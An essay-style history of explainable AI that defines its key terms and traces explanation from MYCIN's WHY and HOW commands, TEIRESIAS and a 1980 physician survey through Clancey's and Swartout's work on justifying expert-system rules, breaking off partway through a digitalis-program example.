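# Explainability in AI: where the term came from, and how its purpose moved from debugging to public accountability

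## What it means to explain an AI system, and to whom

An AI system is explainable if a person can understand why it produced a particular output. Doctors want explanations from programs that suggest diagnoses, lenders from programs that score borrowers, and crash investigators from software that drives cars. Explainability is also a research topic, usually called Explainable AI or XAI, and a principle that governments write into AI policy. In some settings it is a legal requirement.

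Most current AI runs on neural networks, whose rules nobody writes by hand. A training procedure adjusts a great many numerical parameters until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting parameters as "virtually incomprehensible for humans". It gives the example of an image classifier that tells dogs from wolves and may label a dog a wolf because there is snow in the picture. Such a classifier can do very well in tests, so a person who knows only its test score has no reason to suspect a problem. Expert systems, the AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s that reasoned with handwritten rules drawn from human experts, also grew too complicated for their users to follow easily.

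Such a system is usually called a black box, which is slightly misleading. Héder points out in the magazine *ERCIM News* that anyone who holds a machine-generated model can examine every bit of it, but people don't understand what they are looking at. Héder calls this lack of understanding "epistemic opacity". Much of the field's vocabulary exists to distinguish having the information from understanding it.

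### Four words for neighbouring things

The American Heritage Dictionary defines "explain" as "to make plain or comprehensible" and "interpret" as to explain the meaning of something. Beaudouin and colleagues conclude from these definitions that explainability and interpretability are synonyms. Many researchers use the terms that way. Others use "interpretability" only for an understanding of a model's inner workings, or for models simple enough that a person can follow them unaided.

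Transparency means making information about a system available for scrutiny, such as how its developers built it and what data they trained it on. The information does not have to be understandable to any reader. A bank that published every parameter of its credit model would be transparent in this sense, even if its customers understood the model no better than before. Explaining a system means turning that information into something a reader can follow.

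Accountability means that a person or organisation, not the software, must answer to others for what a system does. To hold a bank to account for a decision, somebody has to be able to reconstruct it, so Beaudouin and colleagues link accountability to two more properties. Traceability is the ability to find out which factors went into a decision, and auditability is the ability to examine thoroughly how the system works. Both generally depend on logs, which are records that a program writes immediately before or after it acts.

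Put together, their scheme runs upward. Explainability and interpretability are parts of transparency, transparency contributes to traceability and auditability, and all of them contribute to accountability, which stands at the top as the aim of the whole. It is a handy map, but it settles a good deal in advance. An engineer who wants an explanation only to find a fault, and who owes nobody an account of it, has no obvious place on it. (The same paper deals with engineering needs elsewhere, under the heading of operational requirements.)

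Other writers relate explainability and transparency differently. Beaudouin and colleagues discuss a 2018 work by Waltl and Vogl that treats transparency and interpretability as parts of explainability. In 2019 the European Commission made transparency the broad category, which included explainability, traceability and communication with the people concerned. Orange's *For a contextual approach to explainability* quotes a definition from the engineers' association IEEE, which describes explainability as the extent to which a stakeholder can readily understand information that is already transparently available. Beaudouin and colleagues think these differences matter only as a sign that there is no consensus. That seems right about the labels, but their scheme and the IEEE definition agree in substance that disclosing information nobody can understand is not enough to explain a system.

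Researchers disagree about whether "interpretable" and "explainable" mean the same thing. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) compares sixteen published sets of definitions before proposing its own. It lists six works that equate the two words and eight that separate them, and cites Lipton as an example of both. Rudin's version of the distinction has the most practical content. For her, an interpretable model is one whose designers constrained its form so that a person could use or follow it directly. An explanation is a second account that someone computes afterwards for a model too complicated to follow, and it may not match what the model does. Researchers call such an account post hoc, and they call the closeness of the match its fidelity. Beaudouin and colleagues similarly concede that methods that probe a model only from outside produce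 an educated guess, with no guarantee that it is correct.

### One decision, or the whole system

A local explanation covers a single decision, such as one refused application, while a global explanation describes how the system works in general. Global explanations vary greatly in depth. After a serious accident, a court might need the source code and the training data. In ordinary circumstances, a description like a car's user manual may be enough, covering what the system is for, what data went into it and how well it performs. Google's public account of how its search engine ranks pages is an example of this less detailed kind.

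For local explanations, Beaudouin and colleagues borrow a test from Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2017). A useful one answers at least one of these questions:

- Which considerations weighed most heavily in the outcome?
- Would the outcome have been different if one particular factor had been different?
- Why did the system treat two seemingly alike cases differently, or two seemingly unlike cases the same way?

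A counterfactual explanation describes how changing a factor would affect the result. The best-known form identifies the smallest change in the facts that would have led to the result the person wanted.

Héder traces the word "local" to methods that treat each input as a point in a mathematical space, so that an explanation of one output also holds, approximately, for nearby inputs. It may not hold for distant ones. He suspects that "global" was coined simply as the opposite. One common way to get a global explanation is to build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original and that people can read. A good surrogate lets them predict what the original will do with a new case.

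Beaudouin and colleagues give "post hoc" as another name for local explanation, which can cause confusion because "post hoc" refers to when an explanation is produced, while "local" refers to how much it covers. For example, a surrogate built to approximate an entire model after training is both post hoc and global.

Explaining what a trained model did is also different from explaining how it came to be that way. Someone might ask which factors led to a payment being marked as suspicious, or they might ask about the learning itself, such as what the developers set the training procedure to maximise. For a credit model, that could be the accuracy of its predictions about repayment or the bank's profit. Two banks with the same customers might end up with different models just because they chose different goals.

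### One refused loan

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a trained model. A woman applies, her score falls below the bank's cut-off, and a loan officer turns her down. At least four people may want to know why.

The developer who maintains the model wants to know whether it worked as intended. The low score may reflect a real pattern in how past customers repaid. Alternatively, the software may have treated an empty field on the form as an income of zero, or the model may have relied on an irrelevant detail that happened to coincide with poor repayment in its training data. To find out, the developer needs the exact inputs, the intermediate values and a batch of comparable cases, and will accept a lot of detail.

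The loan officer has the narrower and more urgent problem of whether to accept the score for this customer. A few main factors are enough if they come quickly. If a short employment history lowered the score, but a letter in the file shows that the applicant has just moved from one secure job to another, the officer has a reason to overrule the model.

The applicant wants to know what counted against her, whether it was true, and what she can do about it. For her, a counterfactual is often the most useful answer, if it concerns something she can change. Beaudouin and colleagues observe that a borrower learns more from seeing how a different income would affect the application than from hearing what would happen if she lived in another country. They make an exception for questions like "What would happen if I were male?" because the answer may reveal discrimination, even though she cannot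 act on it in the same way.

A regulator wants to know whether the bank treats similar applicants alike and on lawful grounds, whether it can prove this from its records, and who answers for the system if it cannot. The regulator may have no particular interest in any one applicant, because even a good explanation of a single refusal does not show whether the system is fair or discriminatory.

An answer that suits one of these people can be of little use to another. The developer's file of intermediate values would be nearly useless to the applicant. Her counterfactual, say that a longer employment history would have brought approval, would do little for the developer, because it could be true of either a sound model or a broken one. The regulator cannot judge the bank's lending from her letter, which mentions no other customer. And the regulator's own audit, which compares thousands of borrowers,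 would not help the loan officer decide about the person across the desk.

Adding detail to an explanation does not make it useful to everyone. Beaudouin and colleagues describe a partly self-driving car that fails to slow for a cyclist. The driver could not use a full record of the car's decision-making, and needs only to know, in time to brake, that the car has not recognised the cyclist. Engineers investigating the failure do need the full record, because they could not debug the car from that warning.

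Interests can also conflict. The same paper accepts that a company may withhold details that would expose trade secrets or help people manipulate the system. An applicant who knows exactly which answers raise her score could change them without changing her finances. The bank therefore has a reason to tell her less than it tells its regulator, though she may reasonably suspect that the bank finds this convenient.

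Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) include the audience in their definition of explainability, which the software-quality site arc42 quotes. They call an aspect of a system explainable to a particular addressee in a particular context if there is an explainer who can give the addressee information that enables them to understand that aspect. Calling a credit model "explainable" is therefore incomplete without saying to whom. The explainer can also be someone or something other than the model, such as a loan officer who can put the reasons into plain words.

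The IEEE has made a similar division in P7001, its standard on transparency. The draft that Héder describes divides audiences into users, bystanders (people who do not use a system but may be affected by it), and experts (including auditors, certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in lawsuits). His summary of the list does not mention developers. Héder thinks the mathematical methods of XAI are for the experts. A user of a music service may need only a line saying that other people who listened to this song also liked that one.

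### Four origins of a term

Explainable AI is older as a practice than as a name. In the 1970s, researchers began building AI programs that could answer questions about their own reasoning, of which the medical program MYCIN is the best known. The adjective "explainable" is much older. Graziani and colleagues date it to about 1600, and it appears as "explanable" in a 1610 English translation of Augustine's *City of God*. It had appeared in the titles of AI papers by 1985, when Neches, Swartout and Moore published *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*. The name "Explainable AI" followed in 2004.

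The first use of the noun "explainability" is hard to trace, but an early appearance in AI is in *Explainable Expert Systems*, Cécile Paris's final report to the American defence research agency DARPA. The report presents a framework meant to remedy "limitations to explainability and evolvability" in the expert systems of the day. It is undated on the title page but probably belongs to the early 1990s, since it cites work from 1991 and has a NASA accession number beginning N94. "Evolvability" means how easily programmers can modify a system, and Paris argues that the same design flaws made expert systems hard to explain and hard to maintain. Public accountability is not among the project's two stated goals.

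The noun has no established first use in writing on AI, so this evidence doesn't show that Paris coined it. Anyone who knew the adjective could have formed the noun, in writing or in conversation. *Dates and Dating of Sources and Entries* (2020), a page on the etymology site Wordorigins, warns that a "first known use" is generally just the earliest example a particular researcher has found.

Beaudouin and colleagues wrote in March 2020 that the noun *explainability* was in wide academic and political use but still missing from the major dictionaries. Wiktionary, which is written by volunteers, defines it as the state of being explainable, and Wordnik's *explainability* page reproduces that entry. One of Wordnik's examples comes from a 2009 film blog discussing whether things have natural explanations, so the noun was also used outside computing. It remains unclear when a major dictionary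 first added it.

By 2020 the choice between "interpretability" and "explainability" had come to depend partly on profession. According to Beaudouin and colleagues, data scientists preferred "interpretability", while most policy documents used "explainability", including the 2019 recommendation on AI from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Graziani and colleagues support the claim about data scientists, citing a survey by Adadi and Berrada that found "interpretable" more common in machine learning. The claim about policy has less support, because Beaudouin and colleagues give no count of documents, and Graziani and colleagues find policy texts using "transparency", "explicability" and several other words.

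### Replacement or accumulation

The short history in Beaudouin and colleagues is less neat than the popular account, in which explanation began as an aid to debugging and became an instrument of public accountability. They write that computer scientists of the 1970s and 1980s wanted to make complicated rule-based programs comprehensible to users. By 1993, Gerald Peterson was arguing that neural networks would not be used in critical applications until people could trust them to perform reliably, and that such trust required understanding their inner workings. In their account, interest then faded and returned in 2016 because researchers needed tools to explain the results of multi-layer networks, manufacturers needed explanations for safety-critical products, and the European Union had adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which drew attention to explanation as a matter of law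 and human rights.

Historians of the field disagree slightly on when the early interest in explainability faded. Confalonieri (2020) says the first ideas subsided along with expert systems after the mid-1980s. *Asking Why in AI* extends the classical period to the early 1990s, which fits better with a DARPA-funded project still citing new work in 1991. The paper also argues that explanation has been a key issue in AI because both developers and users have needed reasons for what the systems do.

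Beaudouin and colleagues give three causes for the revival, but only the European regulation concerns what an institution owes the public. The other two are engineering needs that Peterson would have recognised. This is evidence against the view that accountability simply replaced debugging, though a history of about a page is too short to show who was asking for explanations in each decade or what they did with the answers. The duty to give people reasons may also have developed in law, independently of computer science, with the two traditions meeting late. It is therefore unclear whether the purpose of explaining AI systems changed, or whether applicants and regulators added their questions to those that developers were still asking.

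## MYCIN: a debugging command becomes an explanation facility, 1972–1984

MYCIN was an expert system that advised doctors on infections. Edward Shortliffe's *Computer-Based Medical Consultations* describes its task as helping them choose a suitable therapy. Shortliffe wrote his 1974 Stanford dissertation on the program, and a changing group of computer scientists and clinicians worked on it and its offshoots for nearly a decade. One of its explanation commands started as a debugging aid, so MYCIN is the obvious example for anyone who believes that explanation in AI began with debugging.

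Nearly all the evidence about MYCIN comes from the people who built it. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) collected their papers in *Rule-Based Expert Systems* and added chapters looking back on the work. Those chapters, written about ten years after the earliest events, rely partly on memory and don't always agree with the papers.

### Rules, certainty and goals

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted mostly of if–then rules. Rule 009, for example, concludes that an organism is probably *Neisseria* if it is Gram-negative (one possible result of a standard laboratory stain) and a coccus (round).

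MYCIN expressed the "probably" in each conclusion as a number called a certainty factor, which *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe's chapter on how the program works, defines on a scale from −1 to +1. The factor is how strongly one should believe the conclusion if the rule's conditions are certain. For Rule 009 it is 0.8, which MYCIN put into English as "strongly suggestive evidence". The conditions were often uncertain, and MYCIN treated a set of them as only as certain as the least certain one. If that certainty was 0.2 or lower, MYCIN did not apply the rule.

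MYCIN accumulated evidence for each conclusion. In one consultation, the doctor's answer gave *E. coli* a certainty of 0.3, and three rules then raised it to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74. A single rule rarely settled a question, so MYCIN tried every relevant rule instead of stopping at the first one that succeeded.

MYCIN also worked backwards. It started from a goal, such as the identity of an organism, and looked up the rules that could establish it, whereas a program that reasons forwards starts from the facts it has and applies whichever rules they satisfy. To apply a rule, MYCIN had to check whether the rule's conditions held, so each unknown condition became a new goal with its own rules to look up. Some facts, such as the result of a Gram stain, had no rules, so the program prompted the doctor for them.

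MYCIN asked each medical question because it was applying a rule, and it was applying that rule to reach a goal. To explain the question, it only needed to display the rule and the goal. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the 1984 book, says explanation was fairly easy to add because the rules and the backward reasoning were simple. The builders were somewhat surprised that such a simple and well-known method could match experts at all. They point out that MYCIN could have reached the same diagnoses by testing each of the 120 organisms on its list in turn, though a doctor would have found that consultation much harder to follow.

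### From RULE to WHY and HOW

While debugging MYCIN, Shortliffe wanted to see which rule it was working on when it asked a question. He added a command, RULE, that displayed the rule in LISP, the programming language he had written it in. The conclusion of Rule 009, for example, reads `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)`. A programmer could use this to check that the program had reached the right rule, but few physicians could have understood it.

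*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, an unsigned chapter of the 1984 book, describes what happened next. At their weekly meetings, the researchers agreed that showing the same rule in English to a doctor consulting the program would partly justify the question. They then devised a way to translate the rules. The translation required no medical knowledge, because the rules used a small set of basic functions (sixty, by a later count), and each function had an English template with blanks to fill in. A doctor who typed RULE now got a readable sentence, which was the only explanation MYCIN could give when the first journal article about it appeared in 1973.

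In the same year, G. Anthony Gorry of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making* (1973), an essay that the Stanford group later called a landmark. In it, he looked back on a program that advised on acute kidney failure. The program used decision analysis, a mathematical method for choosing between actions whose results are uncertain. It made good decisions, but Gorry thought the method was useful only once someone had reduced a medical problem to a small, well-defined choice. His group had begun another program using AI techniques, and he named explanation as one of three problems it still had to solve.

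He argued that if experts were to use a program and improve it directly, it had to give reasons for its actions in terms that a physician could understand. It had to identify the steps of each deduction and the facts behind them, so that the expert could correct any that were wrong. This is a debugging argument, but the person debugging is a doctor, so it does not fit easily into a history in which explanations served programmers first and users later.

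Gorry's argument concerned the experts who help build such systems. The Stanford researchers found it convincing and extended it to the doctors who would eventually consult the systems. They conceded that their RULE command did not meet his criteria, because it displayed only a single rule and did not let a doctor see the rest of the deduction.

Randall Davis, who joined the project and wrote his thesis there, turned the RULE command into WHY, which the user could repeat to move up the chain of goals one step at a time until reaching the top. He also added HOW, which moved down the chain to show why MYCIN had concluded something or how it would find something out. The project's second journal article, in 1975, had two main topics, explanation and how to get knowledge from experts into the program.

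By this time the need to explain was influencing how the group wrote MYCIN. The explanation commands applied to rules, but the part of the program that selected drugs was ordinary LISP code. William Clancey, then a doctoral student, worked on turning that code into rules so that the commands could explain it. Some dosage calculations were too mathematical to become rules, and the group adapted their code so that MYCIN could explain the doses it recommended.

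### Was the infection caught in hospital?

MYCIN answered WHY and HOW using a trace, a record of the steps it had taken. Scott, Clancey and colleagues call this trace the history tree in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each node stands for a goal and shows how MYCIN tried to reach it, by asking the doctor, by trying rules, or both. It also shows which rules succeeded, which failed and why they failed. When a rule's conditions created a new goal, that goal became a branch below the rule's node. MYCIN could therefore go up the tree to explain why it needed a fact and down the tree to explain how it had got one.

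Scott and colleagues present a MYCIN consultation to identify an organism from a blood culture. After fourteen questions, the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor, who may reasonably wonder how this is relevant, types WHY.

A bare WHY can mean several things, so MYCIN first prints its interpretation, that the doctor wants to know why it matters where the patient caught the infection. The goal one level up the tree is to find the organism's category, the broader group of bacteria it belongs to. Rule 037 connects that goal to the question. MYCIN has already established three of the rule's conditions: the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped, and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). The remaining condition is that the patient did not catch the infection in the hospital. If so, Rule 037 gives strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs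 to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*, and weak evidence (0.1) that it is another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

The doctor types WHY again to ask why the category matters, and MYCIN explains the next step up in its reasoning. It uses the category to determine the organism's identity through Rule 003. One condition of this rule already holds because the blood sample came from a normally sterile source. The remaining condition is that at least one member of the category has the same ability to live with or without air as the organism. If so, the rule gives strong evidence (0.9) for each matching member as the organism's identity.

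MYCIN numbers the statements in its answers so that the doctor can challenge any of them. The doctor can type HOW 1.3 to ask how the program concluded that the organism is facultative. MYCIN replies that Rule 027 gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (living without oxygen). HOW 1.1 does the same for the Gram stain. The doctor entered that result in answer to an earlier question, so MYCIN has no rule to cite and prints "You said so" with the question's number. If the stain result is wrong, the doctor knows that the mistake is in the information given to the program and can go back and check it.

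A second set of routines answered questions typed in English, during the consultation or after it. The language processing was crude, using a dictionary of about 1,400 words and about fifty patterns to recognise types of question, but the technical vocabulary of infectious disease made it workable. These routines could also explain why MYCIN had not reached a particular conclusion. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN found Rule 033, the only rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and reported that the rule requires a coccus. The rule had failed because MYCIN had already established that the organism was a rod.

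These explanations were faithful to MYCIN's reasoning because the program produced them from the rules it had applied and its record of applying them. But they did not justify the rules themselves. A doctor could not use the WHY command to find out why an infection caught outside hospital should suggest the Enterobacteriaceae, a gap that Clancey later criticised.

### A wrong diagnosis and a missing rule

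Davis used the same commands to find mistakes. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program that helped medical experts correct and extend MYCIN's rules without going through a programmer. Explanation came first, because an expert has to find out what the program already knows, and how it used that knowledge, before adding to it.

In his example, MYCIN has just named two likely organisms in a patient's blood infection, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert says that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list and that two other organisms, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a type of *Proteus*, are missing. TEIRESIAS offers to guide the search for the error and starts with *Pseudomonas*.

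It displays Rule 184, which produced the conclusion. The rule gives weak evidence for *Pseudomonas* if the organism is a facultative, Gram-negative rod and its category is unknown. The expert thinks the rule is correct but should not have applied here, because MYCIN should have identified the category as Enterobacteriaceae.

The question is now why MYCIN failed to find the category. TEIRESIAS lists the two rules that might have concluded Enterobacteriaceae and marks the condition that made each one fail. Rule 116 applies only if the result of the Gram stain is unknown, and here the result was known. Rule 050 applies only if the patient caught the infection in hospital, and this patient had not. The expert finds nothing wrong with either rule and agrees that neither should have applied, so a rule must be missing.

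TEIRESIAS then prompts the expert to supply a rule for deducing that the category is Enterobacteriaceae. Davis compares this with asking an expert what the program should know about the patient, which is far harder to answer. The expert using TEIRESIAS has the facts of the case, the rules MYCIN used and the exact point where the reasoning went wrong.

The expert types in a rule with two conditions: the patient has a primary infection of the blood, and the culture came from a site that is normally sterile. TEIRESIAS first misinterprets the English, turning each line into two conditions, and the expert corrects it. TEIRESIAS then compares the new rule with others on the same subject and finds that most of them also mention where the organism entered the body. The expert agrees to add the digestive tract as the point of entry, and the rule is stored as Rule 383. When TEIRESIAS runs the case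 again, *Pseudomonas* is gone and the two missing organisms appear. The new rule corrects all three errors because establishing the category blocks Rule 184 and allows another rule that had failed to succeed.

Before storing Rule 383, TEIRESIAS prompts the expert to explain why it is needed, and saves the answer with the author's name, the date and the patient's case number. Davis wanted this record because the project's experts had sometimes come across an old rule that seemed to make very little sense, and nobody could tell why it was there. The record would also be useful to an auditor, although Davis presents it as bookkeeping.

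Davis states that he created the fault for this demonstration by deleting an existing rule, which he chose because its absence would show off many of TEIRESIAS's features. In the trace, the expert's name is Dr. Davis. The case is therefore good evidence that the procedure works as described, but it does not show that a physician who had not written the software could have found the missing rule.

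Davis places WHY and HOW on a scale of debugging tools. DDT, a tool for assembly-language programs, is at the bottom because it does only what the programmer tells it to and contains no information about the program's subject. BAIL and Interlisp's debugging package are next, working at the level of a programming language. WHY and HOW rank above them because they display the goals and rules of the application itself. TEIRESIAS's guided search ranks higher still because the program leads the search for the error. Davis puts a 1978 program by Brown and Burton at the top because it contained enough knowledge of its subject to find and describe faults on its own.

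The ranking makes sense if a debugger is any tool that shows people what a program did so they can find where it departed from what they intended. WHY does this for medical reasoning, in words a doctor can follow. Davis describes the expert's task as "debugging reasoning rather than code". This depends on his stated assumption that programmers have already debugged the underlying software and only the medical knowledge can be at fault. If the expert thought the conclusion was wrong but could find no error in the reasoning, TEIRESIAS let the expert report this as a last resort, since it might mean a bug in the software.

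### What 146 physicians wanted

The MYCIN researchers had thought it obvious that doctors would want explanations, but did not test this formally until 1980. Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, first published in 1981, reports the results of a questionnaire that asked physicians which medical uses of computers they would accept, what effects they expected from computer consultants, and what such systems should be able to do.

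Teach and Shortliffe questioned two groups. The first consisted of 85 physicians who had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980. For comparison, they wrote to 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local doctors, of whom 61 replied, a response rate of 41 per cent. This gave them 146 physicians. (The unsigned chapter on explanation gives the number as 200, which does not match the survey's own account.)

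The section on what systems should be able to do had fifteen statements. The physicians marked each one on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, which Teach and Shortliffe scored from −2 to +2. These were the three highest and three lowest averages:

| Rank | A consultation system should… | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | be able to explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
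| 2 | be portable and flexible enough to use at any time and place | 1.14 |
| 3 | show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| 13 | never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| 14 | never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| 15 | become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

Doctors rated each statement in the questionnaire separately, so their answers do not show that they cared more about explanations than about correct diagnoses. The statements about accuracy also set perfection as the standard, which the doctors did not expect of human colleagues either. Teach and Shortliffe interpreted the results to mean that physicians would accept a system that performed as well as a human expert, provided that it could also explain itself and was easy to work with. They expected doctors to reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, even if the advice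 was good.

The high rating for explanation was at least consistent. Doctors' opinions about what computer consultants should be able to do hardly varied with their experience of computers or type of practice, although their opinions about the systems' effects did. When half of the course participants filled in the questionnaire again after the course, their average rating for the demands had risen from 0.44 to 0.72, but they ranked the demands in the same order.

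It is uncertain how far this applies beyond Stanford. Teach and Shortliffe acknowledge in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to the country's physicians, because the people on the course had chosen to attend it and the comparison group came from a similar population. Later in the chapter they write that there is no reason to expect markedly different results from a national survey, which is more than their sample supports. Their survey supports the group's early guess about doctors, but it can't have been the reason for building WHY and HOW, because Davis had built them several years earlier.

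On average, the physicians surveyed also thought it somewhat likely that patients would blame the program for errors in their treatment, and that computer consultants would increase government control over medical practice. They firmly rejected using a system's advice as the standard for judging a doctor's work. Teach and Shortliffe did not ask whether any of these views explained why doctors wanted explanations.

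### Five reasons, and which came first

By 1984 the Stanford group had several purposes in mind. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists five overlapping reasons for wanting an expert system to explain its reasoning:

- **Understanding.** Builders and users both need to know what is in the system, the builders to maintain it and the users to use it well.
- **Debugging.** Builders add knowledge a little at a time, so they need to see how the system behaves as it grows.
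- **Education.** Users who learn something from a consultation are likely to come back.
- **Acceptance.** Potential users and their managers will trust a system more readily on new cases if they have followed its reasoning on a few test cases and found it reasonable.
- **Persuasion.** A user has to be convinced that a particular conclusion is correct before acting on it.

Debugging is second on the list, but the list is not chronological. The argument that debugging came first rests on the RULE command. According to the chapter, Shortliffe added the command to help with debugging. The chapter later calls debugging "one of" his original motivations for displaying the rule, so he may have had others.

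In the same chapter, the MYCIN researchers are reluctant to give explanation a single starting point. They describe the ability to explain and defend advice as an early major goal for the program's performance, but say it would be misleading to call explanation a primary focus of the original conception. They had taken SCHOLAR, an interactive program from 1970, as their model and were trying to adapt it for both training and consultation. With hindsight, they think the aim of making knowledge understandable was already present in that model, although they did not at first recognise it as a research problem. They find it "impossible to recall" when anyone first put the idea into words.

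Scott and colleagues give a different account, writing that the explanation system was part of MYCIN's original design and was meant to make the program's decisions acceptable, justifiable and instructive. They do not list debugging among those aims. Their chapter revises a 1977 paper, *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, which begins by claiming that experts and non-experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless "original design" refers to the program as it stood after the first year or two. The 1977 paper was written closer to the events, but it was also written to present a system, and authors presenting a system tend to make its design sound more deliberate than it was.

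The RULE command printed LISP before it printed English, and its first version was for debugging. No source records how long that stage lasted, but it was over by the time the 1973 article was ready, so physicians were among the intended readers of MYCIN's explanations from the project's first journal publication. The most ambitious debugging work was TEIRESIAS, which Davis developed after the group had decided that doctors needed explanations. He built it by extending the commands that served those doctors. In this project, at least, explanation continued to serve debugging after it took on other purposes.

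The 1984 list also touches on accountability, in its discussion of persuasion. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* points out that doctors are morally and legally responsible for what happens when they act on advice, so they have to understand the grounds for a consultant's recommendation and may sometimes need persuading that it is right. Here the explanation goes to the person who must answer for the decision. In the example of the refused loan, this person is most like the loan officer. The list also covers the developer's needs, but it does not mention an explanation for the patient, who corresponds to the loan applicant, or for anyone like the regulator.

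This responsibility remained hypothetical in MYCIN's case. The group had intended from the start to install and test the program on hospital wards but never did, and it retired the medical knowledge base in 1978, although evaluations had rated the program's decisions highly.

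## Explainable expert systems: justification and maintenance, 1977–1993

William Clancey built a tutoring program, GUIDON, to teach MYCIN's rules to medical students. He expected to reuse MYCIN's explanation commands with little extra work, but in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), he writes that he was completely surprised by how little those commands could do for a student.

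### The tetracycline rule

One of MYCIN's rules kept the program from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule had puzzled Clancey since his first months on the project. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay in April 1975 that asked why the rule was so hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant, but not why the rule was correct. (The 1993 paper gives the age as seven.)

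The reason is that the drug builds up in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN's rules did not include this explanation. The steps between the child's age and the decision are the same for every child, so the program could skip them and still choose the right drug. WHY and HOW, which displayed rules and goals, could show a student that MYCIN had applied the rule, but not the reason for the rule.

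A rule's justification matters most in unusual cases. Clancey points out that experts who understand it can break the rule. Suppose tetracycline were the only drug likely to save a six-year-old's life. A doctor would need to know that the rule against giving it to young children protects their teeth in order to weigh that risk against the child's life and set the rule aside.

The order of MYCIN's questions raised a similar problem. The program tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because Rule 535 came before Rule 543. But the order of the conditions within a rule was often deliberate. Some rules checked that a patient was over 17 before checking for alcoholism, because the people who wrote them assumed that children are not alcoholics. The rules did not record this assumption, so a later programmer had to guess why they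 checked age. Clancey reports that people who had not written the rules found them difficult to modify.

He did not think the remedy was to write everything down, because any causal step can be broken into smaller ones. An explanation of the tetracycline rule, for example, soon gets into the theory of chemical bonds. In his view, an explanation satisfies people once it reaches something they already accept, such as the fact that patients don't want black teeth.

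When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they followed, the physicians often couldn't, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly had not been using them consciously. A justification can also be useful without being true. Medical students had long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. Biologists had since discredited the explanation, but it still worked as a memory aid. Somebody therefore has to check a justification, because it makes a claim about medicine, whereas a trace only records what the program did.

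### What the programmer knew

William Swartout of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the same gap in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. The drug strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but it is poisonous in excess and its safe range is narrow. G. Anthony Gorry, whose 1973 essay had impressed the MYCIN group, built the program with two colleagues. Swartout revised it in 1977 so that it could translate its code and the trace of a particular run into English.

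In the spring of 1979, Swartout watched medical students and fellows use the program and answered their questions himself. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, describes the trials as informal and the results as only an indication. Some users asked how the program calculated a quantity, a question its explanation routines could answer. Others did not understand a term. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The program could not have explained this, but Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis.

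The program's translations also included a lot of internal bookkeeping. For a patient with a thyroid disorder, it reported that it had added the condition to one list, removed it from another and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. A physician had to infer from that number that the dose was being reduced.

Swartout used a cake recipe to illustrate the missing knowledge. A cook can follow the recipe without knowing why it includes baking powder, and a program can run correctly without the reasons its programmer had for each step. The obvious solution, storing those reasons as English text alongside the code, was open to two objections. Someone could change the code without updating the text, and the programmer would have to anticipate every question. Davis's TEIRESIAS, which saved an expert's typed reason for each new rule, was open to the first objection.

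XPLAIN, Swartout's next system, took a more ambitious approach. It included an automatic programmer, called the Writer, that wrote the advice program and kept a record of how it had done so. The Writer drew on two collections of knowledge:

- The **domain model** held facts about causes and effects. For example, high calcium and low potassium in the blood both increase the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of parts other than its normal pacemaker to set the beat. This can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. Too much digitalis has the same effect.
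- The **domain principles** were general methods. According to one of them, if a finding causes a danger that the drug also causes, the program should check for the finding and give less of the drug when it is present.

Swartout compared the facts to what students learn in their first two years of medical school, and the principles to what they learn later by watching doctors on the wards.

The Writer started from the goal of administering digitalis and divided it into narrower goals, one of which was to anticipate poisoning. It found the principle for that goal and searched the domain model for findings that fitted it. Calcium and potassium both did, so it copied the method for each and filled in the names of the finding and the drug. It then had to handle patients with both problems. Their dose should be reduced twice, so the Writer passed the result of one reduction to the other. It continued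 in this way until every goal had become a simple built-in operation, such as addition.

### One question about calcium

The old Digitalis Therapy Advisor prompts a physician for a patient's blood calcium level, and the physician types "why?". The program replies that its top goal is to begin therapy, that one step towards this is to check sensitivities, and that it is now checking sensitivity due to calcium.

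All of this is true, and it could help a programmer see which part of the code was running, but it doesn't tell the physician why calcium matters or what the program will do with the number. A separate command would have described the code itself, which sets the factor of reduction to 0.75 if the calcium is above 10 or the patient is receiving calcium intravenously. The physician would then know what the program does, but still not why.

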